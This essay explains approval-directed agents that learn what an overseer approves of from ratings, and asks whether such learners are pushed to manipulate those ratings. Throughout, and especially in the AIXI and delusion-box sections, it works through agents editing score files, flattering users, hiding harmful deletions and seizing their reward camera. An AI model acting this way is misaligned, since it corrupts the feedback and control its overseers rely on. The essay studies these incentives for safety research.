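# Learning what an overseer will approve of from rated examples, and whether the learner is pushed to manipulate the ratings

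## Background: rewards, ratings and an agent that asks what its overseer would approve of

An approval-directed agent is a proposed type of AI agent that chooses each action by predicting how highly a particular person would rate it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the design in 2014 as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. In one version, the agent learns what the person approves of only from example actions and the numerical ratings the person gave them.

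Suppose a program answers mail and books travel for its user, who has scored fifty of its past actions between 0 and 1. An angry message from a supplier arrives, and the program must choose its next action. It could apologise, or forward the message to the user. It could also send her a glowing summary of its week just before she scores its actions, or open the file that holds the scores and edit them. A program built to collect high ratings has an obvious reason to choose one of the last two actions. The reason is much less obvious for a program that only predicts ratings and takes the action with the highest prediction. The question is whether the first fifty ratings push such a program towards tampering with the fifty-first.

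### Rewards and labels

In Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, the agent is the thing that learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step the agent observes its situation and acts, and the environment returns a new situation along with a number, the reward. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a way of acting that makes the total of those numbers large. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. In the simplest case it maximises the expected value of

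G_t = R_(t+1) + R_(t+2) + … + R_N,

where R_(t+1) is the reward that follows the action at step t, and N is the last step. Because the sum runs to the end, an action that pays nothing now can still be the best one if it leads somewhere profitable.

In supervised learning, a supervisor supplies example situations, each labelled with the correct response, and the learner extrapolates to situations outside the set. Sutton and Barto doubt that this is enough for an agent that has to act, because people often can't supply examples that are both correct and representative for unfamiliar situations.

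An approval learner, meaning an agent that predicts ratings and acts on the predictions, combines features of both. It learns from labels, but each label is a score for an action rather than the correct action. It then acts in a world that contains the person who does the labelling.

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto always place the computation of the reward outside the agent. They argue that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. This assumption is harmless for a program learning backgammon, but it fails for the office assistant, whose scores come from a person it writes to all day.

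### Taking the action the overseer would rate highest

Christiano first published his proposal as "Model-free decisions". The text is now available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment). It describes a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered that action at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

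If approval(a) is Hugh's rating of action a, Arthur picks the action with the largest expected approval(a), without summing approval over later steps. Any foresight in Arthur's behaviour has to come from Hugh, who should rate one action above another when he expects it to have better consequences. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) draws the same contrast between an agent that maximises approval for its actions and one that tries to reach a goal.

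Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for captures may find ways to capture pieces but still lose the game. A program trained on wins might play a move that no human understands, and it is rewarded if the move leads to a win. Arthur wouldn't play that move, because Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good. Christiano acknowledges that this isn't optimal. A move has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the decisions can't be better than the weaker of the two could make.

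Preferences can range from narrow ones about a single move to broad ones about long-term goals. In a later post, Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano lists things he might care about in a chess game: that castling looks right, that he keeps his bishop, that he wins, that people respect his research team, that he lives a fulfilling life. Preferences can be narrower still, and concern the individual steps of thought that produce the move. Approval-direction stays near the narrow end of this range. Christiano admits that he doesn't know exactly where along it the important change happens.

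One reason to accept an agent with such a ceiling is that the ceiling is higher than it sounds. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything at the moment of choice, since Arthur only predicts what he would say. The imagined Hugh can therefore spend hours on a decision that the real one would give ten seconds, with powerful computers and a staff of assistants. He can also judge smaller decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next. A very large number of these, each judged well, could add up to play far above Hugh's own. Arthur might also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor. These arguments depend heavily on the rating being hypothetical. That becomes a problem for a learner that has only examples, because its ratings come from a real Hugh, who is sometimes tired and has limited time.

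The other reasons concern safety. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail gently. If Hugh is apathetic and only glances at proposals before rating them, an agent that predicts his approval will do careless work, and somebody will eventually notice. By contrast, a capable system with a slightly wrong goal works against its user and has a reason to conceal the problem. Christiano allowed one exception, where Hugh has approved of actions that hide the mistake.

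He also wanted to avoid making design choices permanent. An agent with the wrong goal may never correct it, and the same may hold for less visible choices, such as its prior beliefs or decision theory. An approval-directed agent has few such choices fixed in advance. When something unforeseen comes up, it does what the overseer favours at that point, which can include repairing its own design. About a year after the first post, he applied the same reasoning to shutdown in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. If the user would rate switching off most highly, the agent switches off, even when it calculates that it could serve the user better by continuing to run.

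That follow-up probably has the best argument for rating actions. To judge a whole future, which may span billions of years, a person would have to become far wiser than anyone now alive. But the overseer needs to know only what the machine knows to judge an action well enough to guide it. Christiano imagines two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is the better bet given the machine's evidence. Once he can do that, predicting his verdict is as useful to the machine as predicting where the diamond is.

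People disagreed early on about how far all this holds when the machine's model of its overseer is wrong. *Act based agents* compares the correct reading of human preferences to a target inside a huge crater. Even a crude model of people is enough to predict that the user wouldn't approve of an action that kills her. With any model that lands in the crater, the agent will also ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating her, and her answers will then correct the model's remaining errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI alignment field, objected to this optimism, according to a comment by Christiano on the post. The crater argument doesn't help with the question about ratings, because it depends on the model describing the user as she is before anyone has manipulated her.

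Nearly all of these advantages depend on the overseer's judgement. The overseer notices the slack work, approves the repairs and decides when the machine should stop. If the agent would gain by changing that judgement, those advantages are all at risk at once.

### Three ways to tell the machine what approval is

Arthur still needs a way to find out what Hugh approves of. Christiano assumed a black box that does the hard thinking and asked how one would define approval for it. The answer depends on what inputs the box can take.

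The most convenient box can interpret ordinary language and assign a probability to any sentence. The designer gives it the question, "If Hugh understood the current situation and had a few hours to rate how good action a is, from 0 to 1, what would he answer?" The program uses the box to compute the expected answer for every available action, then takes the action with the highest one. The designer can specify a wiser overseer by rewording the question.

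At the opposite extreme, the box handles only perfectly precise statements, such as "this algorithm returns that output on this input". Someone then has to define mathematically what it means for Hugh to approve of something on reflection. Christiano had attempted such definitions and was hesitant about them, but he found it promising that one could make any progress on the problem in such a minimal setting.

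Harder still, he thought, is a box that only learns functions from examples. It takes pairs of an input x and a value f(x), and predicts the value for a new x. The ratings have to carry the whole meaning of "approval" by themselves. Christiano wrote that he felt "less comfortable" here and wouldn't want to use the method in a high-stakes situation. Whether examples can define approval at all, or whether the machine must first share a vocabulary with its programmers, was one of his three main worries about the whole proposal. (He was cautiously optimistic.)

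Examples are worse than a question in ordinary language because they leave open what a rating refers to. The question refers to what a hypothetical Hugh would say if he were well informed and had time to think. A machine that interprets the question correctly would not treat an edited score file as an answer. Fifty numbers in a file, however, fit "what Hugh would say after careful thought" and "whatever value ends up in the file" equally well. Christiano expected a clever enough Arthur to conclude that the rating of an action refers to whatever Hugh will enter afterwards. On that reading, a rating is an event in the world that Arthur's actions can affect.

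Christiano pursued the examples-only version rather than dropping it to work on the other two. By the time of *Abstract approval-direction*, he preferred supervised learning because it turned a very speculative scheme into something people could build straight away. Other researchers have since built on the idea. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned it into training algorithms. In the training method *MONA* (2025), the agent's foresight still comes from an overseer's approval.

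### "No effort to manipulate"

Christiano claimed that when the learner has only examples, "unlike AIXI, Arthur will make no effort to manipulate these judgments." AIXI is Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which plans to maximise its total reward and which no computer could run. Manipulation means changing the overseer's judgement, or the record of it, so that the ratings change. Christiano reasoned that Arthur simply takes the action with the highest predicted rating. He added in brackets that the prediction depends on what Arthur expects itself to do, since Hugh's later behaviour depends on what Arthur does now. Readers challenged the claim soon after the post appeared, and the remark in brackets proved important.

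Steven Byrnes's *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes a more recent version of the idea, which he takes from the alignment researcher Abram Demski. An agent built to maximise the verdict that a human will eventually give will deceive or manipulate the human to get a good one. If the human as he is now evaluates the plans instead, "brainwash the human" generally does badly, because the human judging it hasn't been brainwashed. Byrnes thinks the idea may have some merit, but nobody can build it literally. An agent would need billions or trillions of such evaluations, so a learned substitute has to make them, and its evaluations may differ from the human's. The substitute would also fail on plans involving ideas that the human has never heard of. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to solve either problem.

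Christiano's phrase "no effort" conflates whether the choice rule scores an action higher *because* it would change the ratings with whether an approval learner can end up manipulating its overseer anyway. Even if the rule gives no credit for changing the ratings, the learner could still manipulate Hugh, because he might approve of a manipulative act or the learner might wrongly predict that he would. Christiano also listed the possibility that somebody other than Hugh gets to enter the ratings. In *Abstract approval-direction* he conceded a narrower push towards manipulation. When the system shows its proposed actions to a person for rating, training favours actions that distort the person's judgement as soon as the person looks at them, whether or not the system ever carries them out. He noted that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

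Uesato and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that tampering depends on an agent's capability as well as its incentives. In their example, which resembles the office assistant, a system regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and optimises for the answer. It may learn to change her preferences so that she is easier to satisfy, for instance by making her more inclined to give high ratings. A system too weak to do this would pass every test, but the incentive would remain when a stronger system replaced it. So an experiment in which an agent leaves its ratings alone can't by itself show that the rule gives no incentive to tamper. A proof about the rule is also limited, because it doesn't establish what a learner with mistaken predictions will do.

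## From a few ratings to a choice of action

Christiano set out the examples-only version of Arthur in one dense paragraph on Arbital. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of what its sensors will show at each step and of how Hugh rates actions at each step. Christiano writes these as observation_T and approval_T(a), where T counts the steps and a is any action open to Arthur at step T. The agent then repeats a loop:

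1. Arthur works out the expected value of approval_T(a) for every available action and takes the action with the highest one.
2. The counter T goes up by one, and Arthur records a new observation.
3. If Hugh likes, he enters a rating approval_t(a′) for any time t and any action a′.
4. Arthur updates its model on the observation and on whatever Hugh entered.

In step 3, Hugh can choose which actions to rate and when. He can rate an action weeks after Arthur took it, once he has seen the results, or rate one that Arthur never took. He can also enter no ratings for months, and Arthur will keep choosing actions based on the ratings it already has.

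Take the office assistant again, with an angry supplier and three possible actions: apologise, forward the message to the user, or pay what the supplier demands. To keep the arithmetic short, let the assistant predict an action's rating by averaging the ratings that action has received, plus one imaginary rating of 0.5 so that an untried action starts in the middle. (A real learner would also compare the situations in which the actions took place.) After earlier complaints, the user rated two apologies 0.8 and 0.7, two forwarded messages 0.6 each, and one payment 0.9. A new complaint arrives at step 20, and the predictions are

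apologise: (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.67

forward: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57

pay: (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70

The assistant pays. A week later the user sees on her bank statement that she had already paid this supplier, and enters 0.1 for the payment at step 20. The prediction for paying falls to (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.50, so the assistant will answer the next complaint with an apology. Suppose she also enters a 1 for forwarding the message at step 20, which the assistant didn't do. The prediction for forwarding then rises to 0.675, just above the one for apologising, so the assistant will forward the next complaint because of a rating for an action it didn't take.

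The rating comes too late to recover the money. But a cleverer assistant might have noticed the earlier payment in the account and predicted at step 20 that the user would later give this action a low rating.

### Why the ratings need degrees

Christiano's simplest advice to Hugh is to give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. That works well enough if Arthur knows exactly how Hugh will rate each action. Arthur usually doesn't know, and Christiano says the scale between 0 and 1 exists to deal with that uncertainty.

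His example is a bridge that may collapse. Arthur puts the chance of collapse at 1%, and also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If it will hold, crossing is the best action and gets the 1. If it won't, waiting gets the 1. The expected ratings are therefore

cross: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

wait: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

and Arthur drives onto the bridge. The sums would be the same if a collapse only scratched the paint, because these ratings record which action turned out best and nothing about how much worse the other one was.

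Hugh could do two things about this, and Christiano thinks he should probably do both. He could rate from Arthur's position, setting aside what only Hugh knows, and give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. He could also make the ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose waiting always gets 0.995, a safe crossing 1 and a collapse 0. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now has 0.995, so Arthur waits.

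More generally, if waiting gets w and the bridge collapses with probability p, Arthur crosses when 1 − p is greater than w. The rating for waiting therefore limits the risk Hugh will accept to 1 − w, or one in 200 in this case. It is hard for a person to rate this precisely. If Hugh rates to two decimal places, he has to round 0.995 to 0.99, which leaves the two actions tied, or to 1.00, and then Arthur won't cross if there is any risk at all. On a scale of five evenly spaced levels, the smallest nonzero limit he can set is 25%. A limit of one in a million would take six decimal places, which people don't use when rating office work. For rare disasters, rating from Arthur's position looks like the better remedy, although Hugh then has to find out what Arthur knew and which possibilities it was considering.

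Developers of language models often collect even less information than a coarse scale provides. They show a person two answers and ask which is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method that learns only from such choices can always find the model its developer would prefer. Their proof compares two models, one better on a medical question and the other better on a question of style. Two developers agree about which answer to each question is better, but one cares more about the medicine and the other cares more about the style. Their data are identical, so any such method gives them both the same model, even though they prefer different ones.

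Whitfill and Slocum then asked labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgements. Labellers reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than just choosing. In a small test where labellers said directly which of two models they preferred, training on the amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for training on the choices. On ordinary chat data, both kinds of training favoured the better answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), but the difference was larger when the researchers weighted each case by the stated amount (56.7% against 52.8%). Labellers did not actually have to pay, so the amounts may be inflated. Even so, the result fits the point of the bridge example, that degrees of preference add information about which mistakes matter.

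Another advantage of rating actions one at a time, as Hugh does, is that a rating can convey more than a comparison. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a comparison conveys a single bit and gives a person no way to say that both behaviours are bad. A rating on a five-level scale can carry up to 2.3 bits. In their method, a person labels whole stretches of a robot's behaviour with grades such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", and the program fits a reward function whose totals put those stretches in the same order. The method matched or beat earlier ones on simulated robots. But fitting only the order discards how much better one outcome is than another, which Arthur needs to know at the bridge. Any function that scores a collapse below waiting, and waiting below a safe crossing, fits equally well. One such function scores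 waiting at 0.5, halfway between the other two, and with it Arthur would cross whenever the bridge was more likely than not to hold.

### Her judgement or the number in the file

A learner can take the user's 0.1 for the payment as her considered judgement of the action (the judgement reading) or as whatever number ends up on record for it (the entry reading). If she has always written down what she thought, updating by Bayes' rule doesn't change the odds between the two readings, even after a thousand more such ratings.

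The readings predict different ratings when something makes the number differ from the user's considered judgement, such as a slip of the finger, a flattering summary or an edited file. If the ratings already include a few such cases, they favour the entry reading. Suppose the user scored three of the fifty actions late on a Friday, when she was tired, and gave each a 0.9 that she wouldn't have given on reflection. A model of her considered judgement that allows for random slips might give each of those scores a chance of 1 in 50. A model of what she actually types, tiredness included, might give each a chance of 4 in 5. Each Friday score then multiplies the odds in favour of the entry reading by 40, and the three together multiply them by 64,000.

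She could correct the Friday scores, but the corrections would also be entries in the file, so "the number that finally stands in the file" would fit them perfectly. This is presumably why Christiano didn't count on the learner settling on the right meaning. His claim that Arthur won't manipulate the ratings has to depend on how Arthur chooses actions.

He suggested two improvements. One was to give the learner facts about approval as well as example ratings, which would move it part of the way towards an explicit definition. The other was to train the learner in a way that prevents it from picking up complicated concepts nobody wants. But the unwanted concept may be the simple one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post, describes a cleaning robot whose owner forbids it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, and asks whether the robot could infer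 the general rule. One commenter was hopeful, because neural networks tend to find simple functions first, and a rule about vases is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only where the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. If a person presses a button to give reward, "reward comes from the person pressing the button" will often be the simplest hypothesis that fits. Similarly, the office assistant's model of the office already contains the score file, so it needs little more to single out the file, whereas "her considered judgement" is hard to define even for people.

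Seven years after the first post, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), at the Alignment Research Center, stated a closely related problem more precisely in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. The designers add a second part, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on answers from people who watched the video, using only cases simple enough for people to get right.

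Two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. In the training cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers. Suppose a thief then swaps the diamond for a fake in a way the camera can't show. The direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator would report that it is still there. If the people who supplied the training answers ever made a mistake, training would favour the human simulator because it copies the mistake, and the tired Friday scores have the same effect.

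The parallel is inexact because Arthur is *supposed* to predict what a human thinks. A human simulator is therefore close to what Christiano asked for in 2014, if it simulates a Hugh who understands the situation. But a Hugh who has seen only the video will approve of a burglary. The entry reading is worse, because it also covers numbers that no version of Hugh would give, such as those an intruder types.

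The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a way to penalise the human simulator directly. The simulator's answers depend only on what a person can see, so the designers could reward reporters whose answers vary with the rest of the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could use that internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that would look right to the human, then answer as if that world were real. Its answers would vary a great deal without being any more honest than the human simulator's.

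Another idea is to teach the learner which ratings count by labelling some as legitimate and others, given under pressure or after somebody edited the file, as illegitimate. The main objection on alignment forums is that by default the learner will take "legitimate" to mean "a human would label this legitimate", so it will still be predicting human approval, now of the ratings themselves. One suggested repair starts with familiar situations, which people understand and rate reliably, and adds less familiar cases in which people thought hard and found that the first rating was wrong. The learner then extends the pattern of error to cases where no amount of thought would expose it. The reply was that the learner first needs good prior beliefs about what a correct judgement is, because nobody can check those last cases. This seems right, and it applies to the vault as well.

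Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano's optimism, mentioned earlier, concerns another function that might fit the ratings. As Christiano describes it in a comment on Arbital, a predictor could sum up the ratings as "the human approves of whatever maximises expected utility", fill in the wrong utility, and predict approval for an action that kills the user. Christiano was not persuaded, because a human would find this prediction comically bad and he thought the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice the error. Ryan Carey, another commenter, thought the optimism might hold for actions like those people normally take, but not for an agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted approval, because such a search tends to find the places where the predictor is wrong.

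### The actions that nobody rates

Arthur predicts what Hugh will say "if Hugh says anything at all", as Christiano puts it. The condition matters because Hugh will never rate most actions. Arthur can estimate an action's average rating only among the cases that Hugh rates, and those cases may be unusual.

Suppose the office assistant has deleted 1,000 emails that it took for junk. If the user investigated every deletion, she would give 0.9 to the 800 that really were junk and 0.1 to the 200 that she needed, for an average of 0.74. Asking her first is a slight nuisance and averages 0.8, so the assistant ought to ask. But she rates only what she notices. Pleased with her tidy inbox, she rates 80 of the harmless deletions, or one in ten. She rates only 2 of the harmful ones, or one in a hundred, because people seldom miss an email they never saw. The average of the ratings she gives is

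(80 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 82 = 0.88

and the assistant goes on deleting. It hasn't tried to influence a single rating. The data simply favour actions whose harm stays out of sight, which is uncomfortably close to what a manipulative assistant would want.

Choosing the cases at random fixes this particular fault. If the user investigates 50 deletions drawn by lot, about 10 of them will be harmful and the average will come out near 0.74. With only 50 cases, bad luck would still put the average above 0.8 about one time in ten. With 200 it would happen well under one time in a hundred. Random choice does nothing, however, for a harm that she can't find even when she looks. (It can also come earlier, if the overseer reviews a random sample of actions before the agent carries them out.)

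Without a random sample, a statistician might weight the ratings instead. The user rates one in ten harmless deletions and one in a hundred harmful ones, so each rating of a harmless deletion stands for 10 cases and each rating of a harmful one stands for 100. The weighted average is exactly 0.74. But this method requires knowing those rates, and the result depends heavily on the two ratings of harmful deletions. If the user had discovered only one harmful deletion, the weighted average would have been 0.81, and the assistant would have kept deleting.

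Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study the same problem for chatbots that learn from signals such as whether a user copies an answer. They write the record as a product,

recorded = liked × reacted,

where each term is 0 or 1. A copied answer is one that the user liked and also bothered to copy. An uncopied answer is ambiguous, since the user may have disliked it or may have liked it and moved on. People often copy a good factual answer, but they rarely copy a piece of friendly conversation however much they enjoyed it.

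Their method estimates both the chance that the user liked an answer and the chance that this kind of answer gets a reaction. If 70% of users like an answer and 10% of users react to that kind of answer, there is still a 68% chance that a silent user liked it. If 90% react, the chance drops to 19%. The researchers tested the method on three datasets with known ratings, hiding labels to imitate silent users. Treating silence as disapproval produced a reward model (a network trained to predict what people prefer) that explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true preferences. The corrected method produced one that explained 31%, 52% and 79%.

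These gains are large, but the guarantee behind them is weaker than "unbiased" suggests. The proof assumes that the estimated probabilities are right, but the record contains only their product. If users copy an answer 7% of the time, it could be that 70% liked it and 10% of those copied it, or that 10% liked it and 70% of those copied it. Distinguishing between these cases requires evidence other than the copying.

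In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the company's live chatbot would get a heart emoji. Users gave one to about 0.1% of messages, mostly in areas such as emotional conversation, recommendations and personal writing, and often to say goodbye. The researchers built a dataset of a million examples and raised the share of hearts to 10%. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts.

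The same model sometimes gave the chatbot lower scores for correctly refusing a request, because users tend not to send hearts in response to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team kept a separate safety score to counteract the bias. A model can evidently predict the recorded reaction very well and still be a poor guide to whether the reply was good.

### Getting more out of each rating

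Christiano noted that records of what an action led to are much more plentiful than records of whether a user approved of it. In his own example, he had written a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use A" or "use B", trained a model to predict his answer, and had the program ask him for more labels when needed.

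*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. An agent may need weeks of experience to learn a video game, more than anyone can score. So the user's feedback trains a reward model, which then scores the agent. The plan depends on being able to learn the user's intentions accurately enough, which the paper lists as an assumption.

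Researchers have recently tried to get the same accuracy from fewer labels, mainly by choosing better questions. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compared several ways of choosing which answers to show people. It found that random choice gives worse results when human time is short, and that methods that adapt to the labels collected so far do considerably better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing comparisons, with a guarantee on how many labels a given problem needs.

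In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a language model write sixteen answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks, all attached to one reward model, each estimated the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another. The system then asked for a choice between the pair of answers on which those estimates varied most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." was informative, while a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would have taught the system almost nothing.

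With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched a standard one that used 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the language model continually, whereas the standard method collected every choice before training began. The researchers got the headline figure, a thousandfold reduction in the choices needed, by extrapolating the fitted curves to a million choices for their method and a billion for the standard one. The "human" choices came from another reward model, which was trained on real human feedback and was also used to evaluate the results. Unlike human raters, a simulated rater doesn't get bored or skip questions. Even 20,000 choices is 400 times the office assistant's fifty ratings.

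Choosing questions this way doesn't distort the data as the user's habits did with the deleted emails. She rated the deletions she noticed, and whether she noticed one depended on how it had turned out. Asghari and colleagues' system picks a pair based on the answers, before anyone has judged them, so among answers that look alike to the system, the ones it picks are no better or worse than the rest.

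The method asks for a rating only where its networks disagree, so it can miss errors they share. If the office assistant trained a hundred networks on the same 82 ratings of deleted emails, they might all predict about 0.88 for the next deletion, and the assistant would not ask. The user would still want to check a few deletions at random.

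## Why AIXI manipulates its reward channel, and what the approval learner does differently

Better questions improve Arthur's predictions, but Christiano's claim about manipulation concerns how Arthur uses those predictions. He compared Arthur with AIXI, which also learns from numbers that a person may supply but chooses its actions differently.

### How AIXI chooses

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, uses the same loop of actions and rewards as Sutton and Barto. In cycle k the agent outputs an action a_k and receives a percept x_k, made up of an ordinary observation and a reward r_k. The agent's lifetime is m cycles. AIXI's action in cycle k is

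a_k = argmax_(a_k) Σ_(x_k) max_(a_(k+1)) Σ_(x_(k+1)) … max_(a_m) Σ_(x_m) (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(x_k … x_m)

- argmax_(a_k) picks the action for which everything to its right comes out largest.
- Σ_(x_k) adds up over all the percepts that the environment might return.
- max_(a_(k+1)) assumes that AIXI will also take the best action in the next cycle, once it has seen x_k. The same pair of steps repeats until cycle m.
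- (r_k + … + r_m) is the total reward from now until the end.
- ξ(x_k … x_m), with the Greek letter xi, is the probability of those percepts, given the past and the planned actions.

AIXI isn't given a model of its environment, so ξ mixes every environment that a computer program could simulate. AIXI keeps the programs that would have produced exactly the percepts it has received so far, and gives each one a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the other's weight. The probability of a future is roughly the share of the total weight held by programs that produce it.

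The reward r_k is whatever number arrives in cycle k, and the rule treats it the same however it got there. The forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* compares the calculation to bars on a screen that AIXI tries to make as high as possible by any available means.

Suppose AIXI took over the office assistant's job, where ordinary work earns 0.7 per cycle. It could instead spend five cycles breaking into the score file, earning nothing, and then give itself a 1 in every later cycle. With 10 cycles left, ordinary work earns a total of 7 and the break-in earns 5, so AIXI works. With 100 cycles left, work earns 70 and the break-in earns 95, so AIXI breaks in. The break-in earns more whenever at least 17 cycles remain. AIXI chooses between the two plans by total reward, just as it would choose between two flights. If the user might later restore the file, keeping her away from it also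 increases that total.

Hutter expected that people would eventually be the agent's environment and would want to dictate to it what is good, "not the other way round". He also noted that nothing prevents the environment from learning from the agent. For example, a user may read a flattering summary written by the agent and then score everything higher.

### A box that rewrites the rewards

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and the world. Along with each ordinary action, the agent sends the box a small program to run on the next percept before the agent receives it. The box initially passes everything through unchanged. A reward-maximising agent can program the box to replace the reward with a 1 and leave the rest of the percept alone, so the agent still sees the world accurately.

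Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most

P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1,

which generously assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P is greater than 1 / (2 − r̄), if not sooner. At the office assistant's 0.7, that is a probability of 77%. An agent that earns more from honest work has to be surer of the box, but no average below 1 rules out using it.

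Ring and Orseau considered three other agents. A goal-seeking agent would use the box to produce observations in which it has reached its goal. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would use the box to make its percepts predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid relying on the box, because it learns nothing from percepts it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. Its reward is already at its maximum, so it only has to protect the code that keeps the box set to 1. They present these results as statements with supporting arguments because they could not prove all of them rigorously. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to find out about the box.

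### Aiming at the true reward instead

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that warning the agent that some of its rewards may be false, and having it pursue the true ones, isn't enough to fix this problem. In their model, every state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one. In one of their examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so the robot observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is.

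An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew all the facts from the start. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, then every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the greatest regret that any agent could have. To see why, take any world and imagine a second one in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r, with a different corruption function that makes the observed rewards the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both. The better it does in one, the worse it does in the other, so in at least one of them its result is no better than halfway between the best and worst possible.

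This covers Arthur too. If any rating could be false in any way, fifty ratings teach him nothing, and fifty thousand wouldn't either.

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the agent go anywhere and stay there, and making good states plentiful. An agent that aims at the true reward can still do as badly as one that aims at the observed reward. In a world of 100 states, both can lose 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1. The observed reward remains the only evidence about the true reward, so both agents go to the state with the highest observed reward and stay there, even if that state is the shower.

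The robot learns the reward of a state only when it is in that state, so it never receives evidence against the shower's reading. Hugh can rate actions Arthur didn't take, which gives Arthur a kind of evidence the robot lacks.

### Would a capable agent go looking for the camera?

The robot comes across its shower by accident, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for such an opportunity. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent gets it as a reward. So far the rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in front of the camera. The agent can test which of the two determines its reward by holding a sheet of paper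 with a different number in front of the camera. The reward turns out to match the number on the paper.

From then on, the agent maximises the number the camera records. An asteroid or a person could always damage the camera, so spending more energy on protecting it always makes the reward slightly safer. Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent, if it could outcompete people, would leave them no energy to survive on.

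The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its world.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of finding things out rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward is what the camera sees.
4. The experiment with the paper is cheap.
5. With enough possible actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that nobody can show to be impossible.
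6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 get the agent as far as the sheet of paper. The catastrophe also depends on 5 and 6.

Critics on the Alignment Forum accepted that the agent would think of the camera hypothesis but doubted that it would act on it. A monk may well believe that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because it would change what he cares about. Training with rewards could similarly produce an agent that cares about something other than reward. In reply, Cohen imagined an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty tries at each. To do well, it has to work out what produces the score and then pursue that. An agent that has learned this strategy in games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would find that it works there too.

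The point about games seems right, but it doesn't settle the matter. An agent could pursue a high score because it likes winning, and such an agent has no obvious reason to hold a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Cohen also accepts that the third assumption can fail. For an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, "I get a reward for winning" is a much simpler theory than one about a memory cell in a computer somewhere on Earth. But Cohen expects economically useful agents to model the real world, so this exception would not apply to them.

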